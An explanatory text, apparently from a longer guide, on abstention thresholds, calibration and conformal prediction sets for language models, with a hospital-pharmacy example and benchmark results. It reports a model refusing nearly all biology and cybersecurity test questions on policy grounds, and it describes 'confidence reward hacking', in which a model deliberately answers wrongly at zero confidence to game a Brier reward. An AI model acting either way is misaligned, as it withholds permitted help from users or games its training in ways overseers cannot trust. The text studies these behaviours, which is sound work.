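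Nurses who keep reading "don't know" may also stop using the system and ask elsewhere. If they turn to a general chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the formula with free reviews gives a threshold of 0.6. Withholding an answer that has a 70% chance of being right would then do harm, even if $L = 4$.

Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. In single test splits of Mariya's data, with a separate temperature for each language, Qwen would answer 66% of the English questions but only 30% of the Arabic ones at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8 it would answer 12% and none, so a hospital using that threshold would in effect offer the system only to English speakers. The two tests cover different material, so language may not be the cause of the gap, but Arabic speakers would still get fewer answers.

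If Qwen answered 60% of the questions in each language, the service would still be unequal, because 31% of its English answers and 49% of its Arabic answers would be wrong. The operator can choose whether to accept a gap in answer rates or in error rates, but would need a better model for Arabic or more reviewers who read Arabic to close both.

### Do language models abstain too much or too little?

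In the main tests of abstention, the common failure is answering too often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, while others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. A model can pass by saying it doesn't know, expressing uncertainty or asking for the missing detail.

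The 20 models tested abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and on almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. When they did abstain, they were usually right to. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

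The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. Another language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences mean little. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that never answers has perfect recall, so Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided it as a main measure in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*. Kirichenko and colleagues checked separately for needless abstention and found little.

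More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which is the pharmacy's net value with $L = 1$. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, even though it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right. The researchers call this share the hallucination rate.

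Scores have since risen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026 that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Gemini's hallucination rate is 11%, and Claude has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. From these figures we can estimate how each model behaves and how it would score with other penalties.

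| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Score, $L = 0$ | Score, $L = 1$ | Score, $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −20 |

Claude is the better model if a wrong answer loses less than about half of what a right answer gains, and Gemini is better if it loses more. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

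Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions on the older version of the test than its predecessor, Fable 5, and had the same net score. The figures imply about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. With $L = 4$, the same change would have lowered the net score by more than five points.

Models sometimes refuse questions because of policy rather than uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI because of its safety policies. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted these refusals as failures and another that let an older Claude model answer instead. Changing a confidence threshold would not affect such refusals, but they are as unhelpful to a biologist as any other unanswered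 question.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the case $L = 0$, in which abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. On such a test in English, Qwen would score 56% if it answered every question and 18% if it answered only the fifth it was most confident about.

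They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule solved for $L$, so a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

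Some evidence supports the link between rewards and guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made it abstain less. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correctness often harms calibration as well. Developers plausibly choose these training rewards to do well on leaderboards, but neither finding tests that.

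At least one prominent leaderboard now gives some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of its index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, we calculate that a guess improves the index only if it has at least a 59% chance of being right. But the index also includes tests such as HLE-Diamond, where abstaining still earns nothing.

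Training a model with rewards for honest confidence can also encourage it to give wrong answers deliberately. Suppose a model loses points according to the Brier score and has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If it states a confidence of 0.6, it loses 0.24 points on average, but if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and observed it on practical datasets.

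RLCR, the training method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* that earlier lost its calibration on factual questions, avoids this problem by adding 1 point for a right answer. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so trying is always better than failing on purpose. If the Brier penalty counted double, the average would be $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, and failing on purpose would again score higher on those questions. Tan and colleagues show that the safe reward schemes are essentially averages of Kalai and colleagues' penalty over many confidence targets.

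Developers can also train models directly for selective answering. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* describes SelectLLM, which fine-tunes a model to do well on the questions it answers. SelectLLM improved abstention compared with standard methods on general and medical questions.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

An operator who rents a model from another company can't retrain it but can write the payoffs into the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The break-even probability of being right is then 1.4/2, or 70%. The prompt also asked models to state their confidence and listed five principles about honesty, humility and evidence.

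They tested it on PopQA, a set of answerable questions, mostly about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, so they could count how many right answers it had withheld. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with net values per 1,000 questions calculated as for Qwen. The confidence threshold in the third row was set to give the same answer rate as I-CALM.

| Method | Answer rate | Error rate | Share of right answers withheld | Net value, $L = 1$ | Net value, $L = 4$ |
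|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 97% | 53.3% | 1% | −64 | −1,615 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 53% | 162 | −29 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 18% | 200 | −347 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 19% | 164 | −437 |

The plain instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its right answers, and Zong and colleagues consider it impractical. But its net value is about the same as I-CALM's when $L = 1$, and higher when errors are penalized more heavily. With Llama 3 8B, the instruction was useless because the model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

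The researchers measured how well abstention was targeted by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. On average, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than a confidence threshold at the same answer rate. But this average combines gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for a Gemini model with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. Broader tests covered 15 combinations of model and dataset, and in 14 of them the full prompt did better than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining.

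The models did not adjust their abstention to the payoffs as Chow's rule requires. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the break-even probability rose from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini nevertheless withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When "I don't know" earned 40 points, abstaining was the better choice at any confidence, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers.

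Stating the payoffs in the prompt therefore makes a model more cautious but doesn't set a specific confidence threshold. An operator who needs a specific threshold should measure the prompt's effect on held-out questions, or ask the model to state its confidence and apply the threshold outside the model.

### When errors cannot be undone

The case for heavy abstention is strongest when a mistake is permanent, as with a fatal dose or a deleted archive. If $L = 99$, the threshold is 0.99. Qwen is right on 90% of its most confident fifth of answers, so even these stop being worth giving once an error does about nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Beyond that point, it may be best to answer almost no questions.

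Chow's rule may lead to too little abstention because it lets 99 one-point gains make up for one 99-point loss. A hospital may reject that trade if the gains are a few minutes saved for many nurses and the loss is one patient's life.

A system can be more cautious about some questions than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes the cost of abstaining a function $c(x)$ of the input, measured against an error cost of 1, and the system answers when its highest probability exceeds $1 - c(x)$. The pharmacy could require 99% for the dose of a dangerous drug and 50% for the shelf where it is stored. Pharmacists would then handle the dose questions that fall below 99% and spend little time on shelf questions.

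Abstaining works only if the question can wait. When a poisoned patient needs an antidote within minutes, a delay can cause harm as permanent as a mistake would. If the right antidote earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 99 and giving none loses 60, the threshold is $(99 - 60)/100 = 0.39$, so the system should answer even when it is only 40% sure.

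## Does the conformal guarantee depend on a well-calibrated score?

The guarantee of average coverage does not depend on calibration, because the earlier proof works for any score. The score does affect how many candidates the sets contain and how evenly they cover different kinds of question. Better calibration can improve one of these while making the other worse.

### Sets from a useless score

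Suppose the pharmacy ignores its model and gives every option a random nonconformity score between 0 and 1. With 19 held-out questions, the threshold is the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers, which is 0.9 on average. The right answer to a new question scores at or below the threshold 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but so does each wrong answer. The sets therefore contain 3.6 of the four options on average, and about two thirds of them contain all four. Jais's Arabic sets were only slightly better.

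*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* also uses random noise to show that the guarantee always holds but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score. A misleading score is worse than a random one. Suppose the right answer is the model's first choice for 80% of questions, its second for 12%, its third for 5% and its last for 3%. If the nonconformity score is the option's rank and the held-out set is large, the threshold is 2, and sets of two options have 92% coverage. If a programmer reverses the ranks by mistake, the right answer has the worst possible score on 80% of questions. Every set then includes every option, so coverage is 100% and the sets are useless.

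The score doesn't even have to be a probability. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use distances between a language model's internal representations of texts. For each candidate label, they divide the input's average distance to the nearest examples with that label by its average distance to the nearest examples with other labels. This ratio can exceed 1, so it can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated, but the coverage theorem still applies to it.

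Even when the score comes from a probability, its calibration can change without affecting the sets. As in selective prediction, a strictly increasing change to the scores keeps their order, and the threshold moves with them. If the pharmacy squared every option's probability, 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.5 would become 0.25. This would ruin the calibration, but every nurse would see the same lists.

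### A method that does need calibration

One way of building sets does depend on calibrated probabilities, which may explain why people think conformal prediction does too. The pharmacy could skip the held-out questions and add options from most to least likely until their probabilities reach 90%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that these sets have the right coverage if the model is fully calibrated, meaning that among questions with the same four probabilities, each option's probability matches how often it is right. The paper adds that full calibration is often too much to expect in practice.

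Conformal prediction uses the held-out questions to choose the total probability at which to stop adding answers to a set. If the model is overconfident, that total may have to reach 98% before the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time. The pharmacy then uses 98% as its threshold, but the model remains just as overconfident.

Many researchers nevertheless apply temperature scaling before they build conformal sets. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* that these researchers assume more accurate probabilities will produce better sets.

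### Average coverage can hide a group with none

*A Gentle Introduction* gives an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but conditional coverage for the smaller group is zero.

A milder version could easily happen in the pharmacy. Suppose 90% of questions are about doses and 10% are about drug interactions. The model's probability for the right answer is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for dose questions, and between 0 and 1 for interaction questions. With a very large held-out set, the pharmacy would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.53. Overall coverage is 90%, but the sets contain the right answer for 95% of dose questions and only 47% of interaction questions.

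The pharmacy can fix this by computing a separate threshold for each group. It would keep dose options with probability at least 0.55 and interaction options with probability at least 0.10. Coverage is then 90% in both groups, but the lists for interaction questions become much longer. The theorem applies within each group because a new question is exchangeable with the held-out questions from the same group.

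Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every input, but no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a known result about predicting a number, such as a change in blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage at every input for every possible data distribution, then when inputs vary continuously, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. For a choice among labels, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, note that a method with the same guarantee has to return every label.

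A held-out set almost never contains the exact input that comes next. Patients with similar ages and blood tests may all have responded the same way, but the relation between those measurements and the response could jump at this patient's exact values. A guarantee for every distribution has to allow for such a jump, so the method can't rule out any response for this patient.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. An easy way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$, which is 99% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The intervals then miss the right answer for at most 1% of all inputs, so even if every miss fell in one group with 10% of the inputs, that group's error rate would be at most 10%. However, this makes the intervals very wide,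 and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

As with multicalibration, a useful guarantee is possible for a limited list of groups if the operator names them in advance and has enough labelled examples from each. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 held-out examples, which typically keeps the true coverage of a 90% target between 88% and 92%. At that number per group, ten groups would need about 10,000. Other methods accept approximate coverage or add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

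An operator can also set a separate threshold for each class, so that a rare disease gets the same coverage as a common one. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an example in which two classes make up 95% and 5% of cases. A single measurement is normally distributed in each class, with a mean of −1 for the common class and 1 for the rare one, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. We can calculate from these figures that always returning the likelier class gives 96% coverage overall, but only 32% for the rare class.

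With class-wise thresholds, the method compares each candidate label only with held-out examples that have that label. The operator doesn't need to know the new patient's disease to use them. These thresholds make sense for diagnoses but not for most multiple-choice questions, where "option C" means something different each time.

### Three common scores

Most experiments on calibration and conformal prediction use one of three nonconformity scores. Let $\pi_{(1)} \ge \pi_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the model's probabilities in descending order, and let $r$ be the rank of candidate $y$. The scores are

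$$s_{\text{LAC}} = 1 - \pi_{(r)}, \qquad s_{\text{APS}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \pi_{(i)}, \qquad s_{\text{RAPS}} = s_{\text{APS}} + \lambda \max(0,\, r - k).$$

LAC, the least ambiguous set-valued classifier, is the score that the pharmacy has used all along. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add up the probabilities from the top option down to the candidate. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty $\lambda$ for each rank beyond $k$, to keep long lists of unlikely options out of the sets. For a question with probabilities of 0.41, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.07, the scores with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$ are:

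| Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

In APS and RAPS, researchers often count only a random fraction of the candidate label's own probability, which brings coverage closer to the target.

Sadinle and colleagues prove that LAC produces the smallest sets on average for a given coverage if the probabilities are exactly right for each input. Adding an option to a set increases its size by 1 and its chance of containing the right answer by that option's probability. Adding the most probable options first, whichever question they belong to, therefore reaches the target coverage with the fewest options. This is the same as keeping every option whose probability is above a single cut-off.

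For example, suppose half of all questions are easy, with option probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and half are hard, with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The target is 80% coverage. LAC keeps one option for easy questions and two for hard ones, so the average set size is 1.5 and the average coverage is 82.5%. But coverage is 95% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. Reaching 80% on both kinds requires three options for hard questions, which raises the average set size to 2.

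APS aims for this more even coverage. With exact probabilities and a threshold of 0.8, it would add options to each question's set until the set contained at least 80% of the probability. Its sets are therefore larger than LAC's even when the model's probabilities are exact.

LAC produces the smallest sets even without exact probabilities, as long as the probabilities it uses rank all pairs of question and option correctly, because the held-out questions determine the cut-off. Selective prediction also requires good ranking, but only among the model's top answers.

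### When temperature scaling makes the sets larger

Xi and colleagues used ResNet50, an image classifier, and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to test the assumption that calibration helps. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 8.79% to 3.62%, but at a target of 90% coverage, the average APS set grew from 4.91 to 6.69 labels and the average RAPS set from 2.56 to 3.58. The five other calibration methods they tried also lowered the ECE and made both kinds of set larger. Coverage stayed at 90% throughout. The largest APS sets, about 12 labels, came from two methods that change how the model is trained.

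Dabah and Tirer independently found the same pattern and also measured coverage within classes. In the table, the coverage gap is the average distance from 90% coverage among the 5% of classes furthest from it. Each cell shows the values before and after temperature scaling.

| Classifier | Temperature | LAC set size | APS set size | APS coverage gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
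| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Temperature scaling made APS sets larger but brought coverage of the worst-served classes closer to the target. It hardly changed the size of LAC sets, and LAC's coverage gaps showed no clear trend. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the photos got larger APS sets, about half had sets of the same size, and the rest got slightly smaller ones, so the growth was not due to a few extreme photos.

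An overconfident model gives some hard photos sets that are too short, so those sets miss the right label more than 10% of the time. Flatter probabilities make the sets for such photos longer, so these results don't mean that calibration made APS worse. Dabah and Tirer left the theory of this improvement in coverage to future work, but the improvement fits the purpose of APS, which relies on accurate probabilities to spread coverage evenly.

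### Why flatter probabilities affect APS and not LAC

Raising the temperature moves probability from the top classes to the many unlikely ones. This lowers the APS scores of all but the last class, so the threshold falls too. The sets grow if the scores for a typical photo fall more than the threshold does.

Suppose a classifier has 100 classes. On a typical photo, one class has a logit 7 higher than all the others. On a hard held-out photo, five classes tie for the highest logit, the other 95 are 5 lower, and APS counts the correct class fifth. Suppose also that this hard photo sets the threshold at both temperatures, and that APS adds classes until their total probability reaches the threshold.

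| | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical photo: probability of the top class | 0.917 | 0.518 |
| Typical photo: probability of each other class | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| APS threshold, from the hard photo | 0.887 | 0.596 |
| APS set for the typical photo | 1 class | 18 classes |
| LAC cut-off, from the hard photo | 0.177 | 0.119 |
| LAC set for the typical photo | 1 class | 1 class |

The hard photo's probabilities were already spread over several classes, so it loses less than the typical photo does. At the higher temperature, APS has to add 17 very unlikely classes to make up the difference. LAC compares each class separately with the cut-off of 0.119, so it excludes a class with a probability of 0.005.

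This also explains why the effect was small on CIFAR-10. The model there was right on about 95% of photos, so the top class alone was usually enough for 90% coverage, and there were only nine other classes to add.

The mathematical results are less conclusive than the experiments. Dabah and Tirer prove that a higher temperature lowers the APS threshold, but their explanation for the larger sets relies on small changes around a hard example. Xi and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the average set size falls as the temperature falls, though the average size itself could still rise while staying below that bound.

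When Xi and colleagues lowered the temperature to between 0.12 and 0.2, the sets stopped shrinking and grew, because the computer rounded tiny probabilities to zero. APS could then no longer distinguish between the unlikely classes and sometimes included all of them.

The sets do not keep growing as the temperature rises. At an extremely high temperature, all 100 probabilities are nearly equal, so the APS score depends almost entirely on rank. Dabah and Tirer's ResNet50 had the right class among its top five for 95.4% of CIFAR-100 photos. Sets of at most five labels would therefore be enough for 90% coverage, whereas the sets at the calibrated temperature averaged 9.14 labels. But easy and hard photos would get sets of almost the same size.

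This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the others. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) describes a module that adjusts a classifier's probabilities on CIFAR-100. During training, the predictions became more confident, with average entropy falling from 6.3 to 1.1, and the average prediction set grew from 17.3 to 58.6 labels. The maximum entropy for 100 classes is about 6.6 bits, so these predictions started out almost uniform, whereas Xi and colleagues studied a classifier that was already confident.

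Evidence from other models mostly agrees with the two main studies. *LATA* (2026) tested models that match medical images with text, at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4. APS and RAPS sets grew with temperature, while LAC sets hardly changed. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) likewise found that sharper probabilities made the adaptive sets smaller.

### When calibrated scores gave smaller sets

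In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They applied temperature scaling to a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, built sets with a target coverage of 99%, and found that scaling noticeably reduced the size of the largest sets.

Their method keeps every label above a single probability cut-off, so it corresponds to LAC, not APS. They also set a much higher coverage target and emphasized the largest set instead of the average. Their finding is therefore compatible with the small changes in average LAC set size at 90% coverage.

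Park and colleagues explain how temperature scaling can help even though it never changes the order of options within an input. Suppose one input has probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and another has 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Any cut-off low enough to keep the second input's 1/4 option also keeps all three options of the first. At a very high temperature, the second input's probabilities become about 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while the first input's stay the same. A cut-off of 0.4 then keeps two options for the second input and none for the first.

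Such a change helps if the new order is closer to the truth than the old one. In Xi and colleagues' tests, scaling changed the average LAC set from 2.23 to 2.34 labels for one classifier, from 1.88 to 1.83 for another and from 1.68 to 1.65 for a third. LAC sets were typically smallest at a temperature of about 1.

Calibration can go together with small prediction sets, although lowering the ECE is not a reliable way to get them. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a calibration method that jointly adjusts uncertainty from noise in the data and from the model's lack of knowledge. At coverage targets of 99% and above, its sets were about as small as those of competing methods, or smaller.

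Improving the model is a more dependable way to get smaller prediction sets. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives an upper limit on average set size that rises with the model's generalization error, which measures how much worse it does on new data than on its training data. The limit falls as the held-out set grows. The paper suggests using between $10/\alpha$ and $100/\alpha$ held-out examples, which is 100 to 1,000 for 90% coverage ($\alpha = 0.1$).

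### Separate temperatures for reporting and for building sets

An operator who wants both accurate percentages and suitable prediction sets can use a different temperature for each. Dabah and Tirer recommend fitting one temperature for calibration and using it only for the confidence shown to people. A second temperature, used only for APS or RAPS, controls the balance between small sets and even coverage.

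The operator can estimate this balance on the examples used to fit the first temperature, but needs a separate batch to set the conformal threshold. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), which builds sets of possible next words or word fragments, may have used one batch for both steps. It used its "calibration set" to choose a temperature of 0.1, the one of five candidates that gave the smallest sets, with 89.7% coverage. Reusing the batch may do little harm with so few candidates.

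Xi and colleagues automate the choice with conformal temperature scaling (ConfTS). It looks for the temperature $t$ that minimizes the average of

$$\bigl(\hat{q}(t) - s(x, y, t)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat{q}(t)$ is the APS threshold at that temperature and $s(x,y,t)$ is the score of the right answer. The ideal threshold for a question would equal the right answer's score, because the set would then stop as soon as it contained the right answer. ConfTS brings the common threshold as close as possible to these ideal ones.

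On ImageNet, ConfTS reduced the average size of APS prediction sets by 38% to 84% across six classifiers at 90% coverage. For ResNet50, a temperature of 0.705 cut the average from 9.06 labels to 4.79. Every temperature was below 1, so ConfTS made the probabilities sharper. If the classifier was already overconfident, showing users the sharpened probabilities as confidence would be a mistake.

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that ConfTS may not help with conditional coverage. It may even harm conditional coverage, since lower temperatures widened the coverage gaps in Dabah and Tirer's tests. A hospital worried mainly about poor coverage of rare diseases should accept larger prediction sets or use a separate threshold for each disease. If the classes matter about equally and staff have little time, smaller sets may be the better choice.

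### Free text

An LLM that writes an answer in its own words has no fixed list of options. The blog post *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs* lists methods that instead make guarantees about the claims in an answer or about a set of sampled answers.

Conformal factuality splits an answer into separate claims, gives each one a confidence score and deletes those that score too low. To set the threshold, the operator takes held-out answers whose claims people have checked and records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the value at the usual conformal position in the sorted list of these scores. If the system keeps only claims that score above $\hat{q}$, then every claim it keeps is true with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is the same as for the pharmacy's lists.

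Suppose every answer has ten claims, of which two are false, and the target is 90%. If a single threshold puts every false claim below it and every true claim above it in all answers, the filter can keep all eight true claims. If the confidence scores are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, both false claims must fall below the threshold 90% of the time, so $\hat{q}^2 = 0.9$ and $\hat{q} = 0.949$. The filter then keeps about 5% of the claims, an average of about half a claim per answer, and leaves 59% of the answers empty.

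A perfectly calibrated score can do even worse. If eight out of ten claims are true and the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, its calibration error is zero. But the highest confidence of a false claim is 0.8 in every held-out answer, so the threshold is 0.8 and the filter deletes every claim. The guarantee still holds because an empty answer contains no false claims.

Conformal language modeling, which the blog post attributes to Quach and colleagues (2024), samples answers from a model until a stopping rule is met and uses a second rule to discard poor ones. It sets both rules using held-out questions, so that the remaining answers include at least one acceptable answer with high probability.

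The number of samples the system needs depends on both the model and the score. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being acceptable, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 5%, it takes 45 attempts to reach 90%. A good score lets the system stop early on questions where success is likely and continue on those where it is not. With a poor score, the system may have to generate dozens of answers to every question.

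With free text, the coverage target may also be unreachable. A multiple-choice system can always reach its target by returning every option, but a free-text system cannot return every possible text. If the model never produces an acceptable answer to 15% of questions, no stopping rule can reach 90% coverage. Better calibration would not fix this, so the operator has to lower the target, let the system abstain or find a better model.

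### What people can do with the sets

Set size matters because someone usually has to choose from the set. Suppose a pharmacist picks the right answer 70% of the time from four options, 75% from three that include it, and 85% from two that include it. If the pharmacist must choose from a prediction set with 90% coverage, sets of two give an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Sets of three give 67.5%, which is worse than the 70% the pharmacist achieves without the system. Both set sizes meet the guarantee, but only sets of two remove enough wrong options to make up for the right answers they miss.

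*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri et al., 2023) proposed a system of this kind. The expert must choose from the prediction set, so they don't have to judge when to trust the model. In tests with real and simulated expert predictions, the system could make experts more accurate.

Another study they cite, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* by Cresswell and colleagues (2024), was a randomized trial in which people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Average size is therefore not the only thing that matters. When sets are short for easy questions and long for hard ones, people can also use the length to judge when to be careful, and a very high temperature would remove that signal.

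Shorter lists can help language models too. The blog post describes asking a model a multiple-choice question, removing the options outside the prediction set and asking again. Accuracy improved almost steadily as the number of options fell.

### An accurate version of the claim

The conformal guarantee does not require a well-calibrated score, so the web guide's claim about such scores is imprecise. If the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, and the operator fixes the score function before using the held-out examples, a conformal set contains the right answer with an average probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The size of the sets and their coverage for particular kinds of input depend on how the score ranks candidate answers across inputs, so recalibration affects size and coverage only when it changes that ranking.

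## What happens to conformal coverage when inputs or model settings change?

Conformal coverage can fall far below its target when the held-out examples no longer resemble the new ones. Researchers call the guarantee "distribution-free" because it works for any distribution, and the operator doesn't need to know which. But the held-out and new examples must be exchangeable, so the guarantee can fail when the distribution changes. The web guide is therefore only half right that conformal methods provide formal guarantees whatever the distribution of the data.

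### A threshold fitted on easy questions

In the earlier pharmacy example, the right answer's probability was spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for dose questions, and between 0 and 1 for drug interactions. Suppose the pharmacy collects a very large held-out set in a month when nurses ask only about doses. To reach 90% coverage, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.55. Then the hospital opens a ward for patients who take many drugs, and nurses start to ask about interactions too. The right answer passes the cut-off for only 45% of these questions. If a share $u$ of new questions is about interactions, coverage is $0.9 - 0.45u$, or 67.5% when the two kinds are equally common.

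The reverse mistake, applying a cut-off fitted on interaction questions to dose questions, raises coverage. Every right answer to a dose question would pass the cut-off of 0.10, but the lists would be longer than necessary. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that without further assumptions, an operator can't know in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low.

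### The same questions at a different setting

Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They ran each model at twelve settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Quantization lowers precision by storing the model's weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit. Operators often change such settings after testing, for example to fit a model onto a cheaper machine.

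The table shows average coverage over the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% coverage target and LAC as the nonconformity score. MobileActions contains requests to a phone assistant, and DBpedia-14 contains encyclopedia entries to be sorted into 14 classes.

| Benchmark | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
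|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, using a threshold calibrated under a different setting cut coverage by about 26 percentage points on average, with the same questions and no retraining. The average set also shrank from 7.1 options to 4.0, so an operator who looked only at set size might have thought the system had improved.

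In earlier experiments, researchers changed the temperature without harming coverage, but they fitted a new threshold each time. The first section's question, whose four options have logits of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, can illustrate what happens when the threshold stays the same.

| Option | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | Probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.973 | 0.533 |
| Second | 0.018 | 0.196 |
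| Third | 0.007 | 0.153 |
| Fourth | 0.002 | 0.119 |

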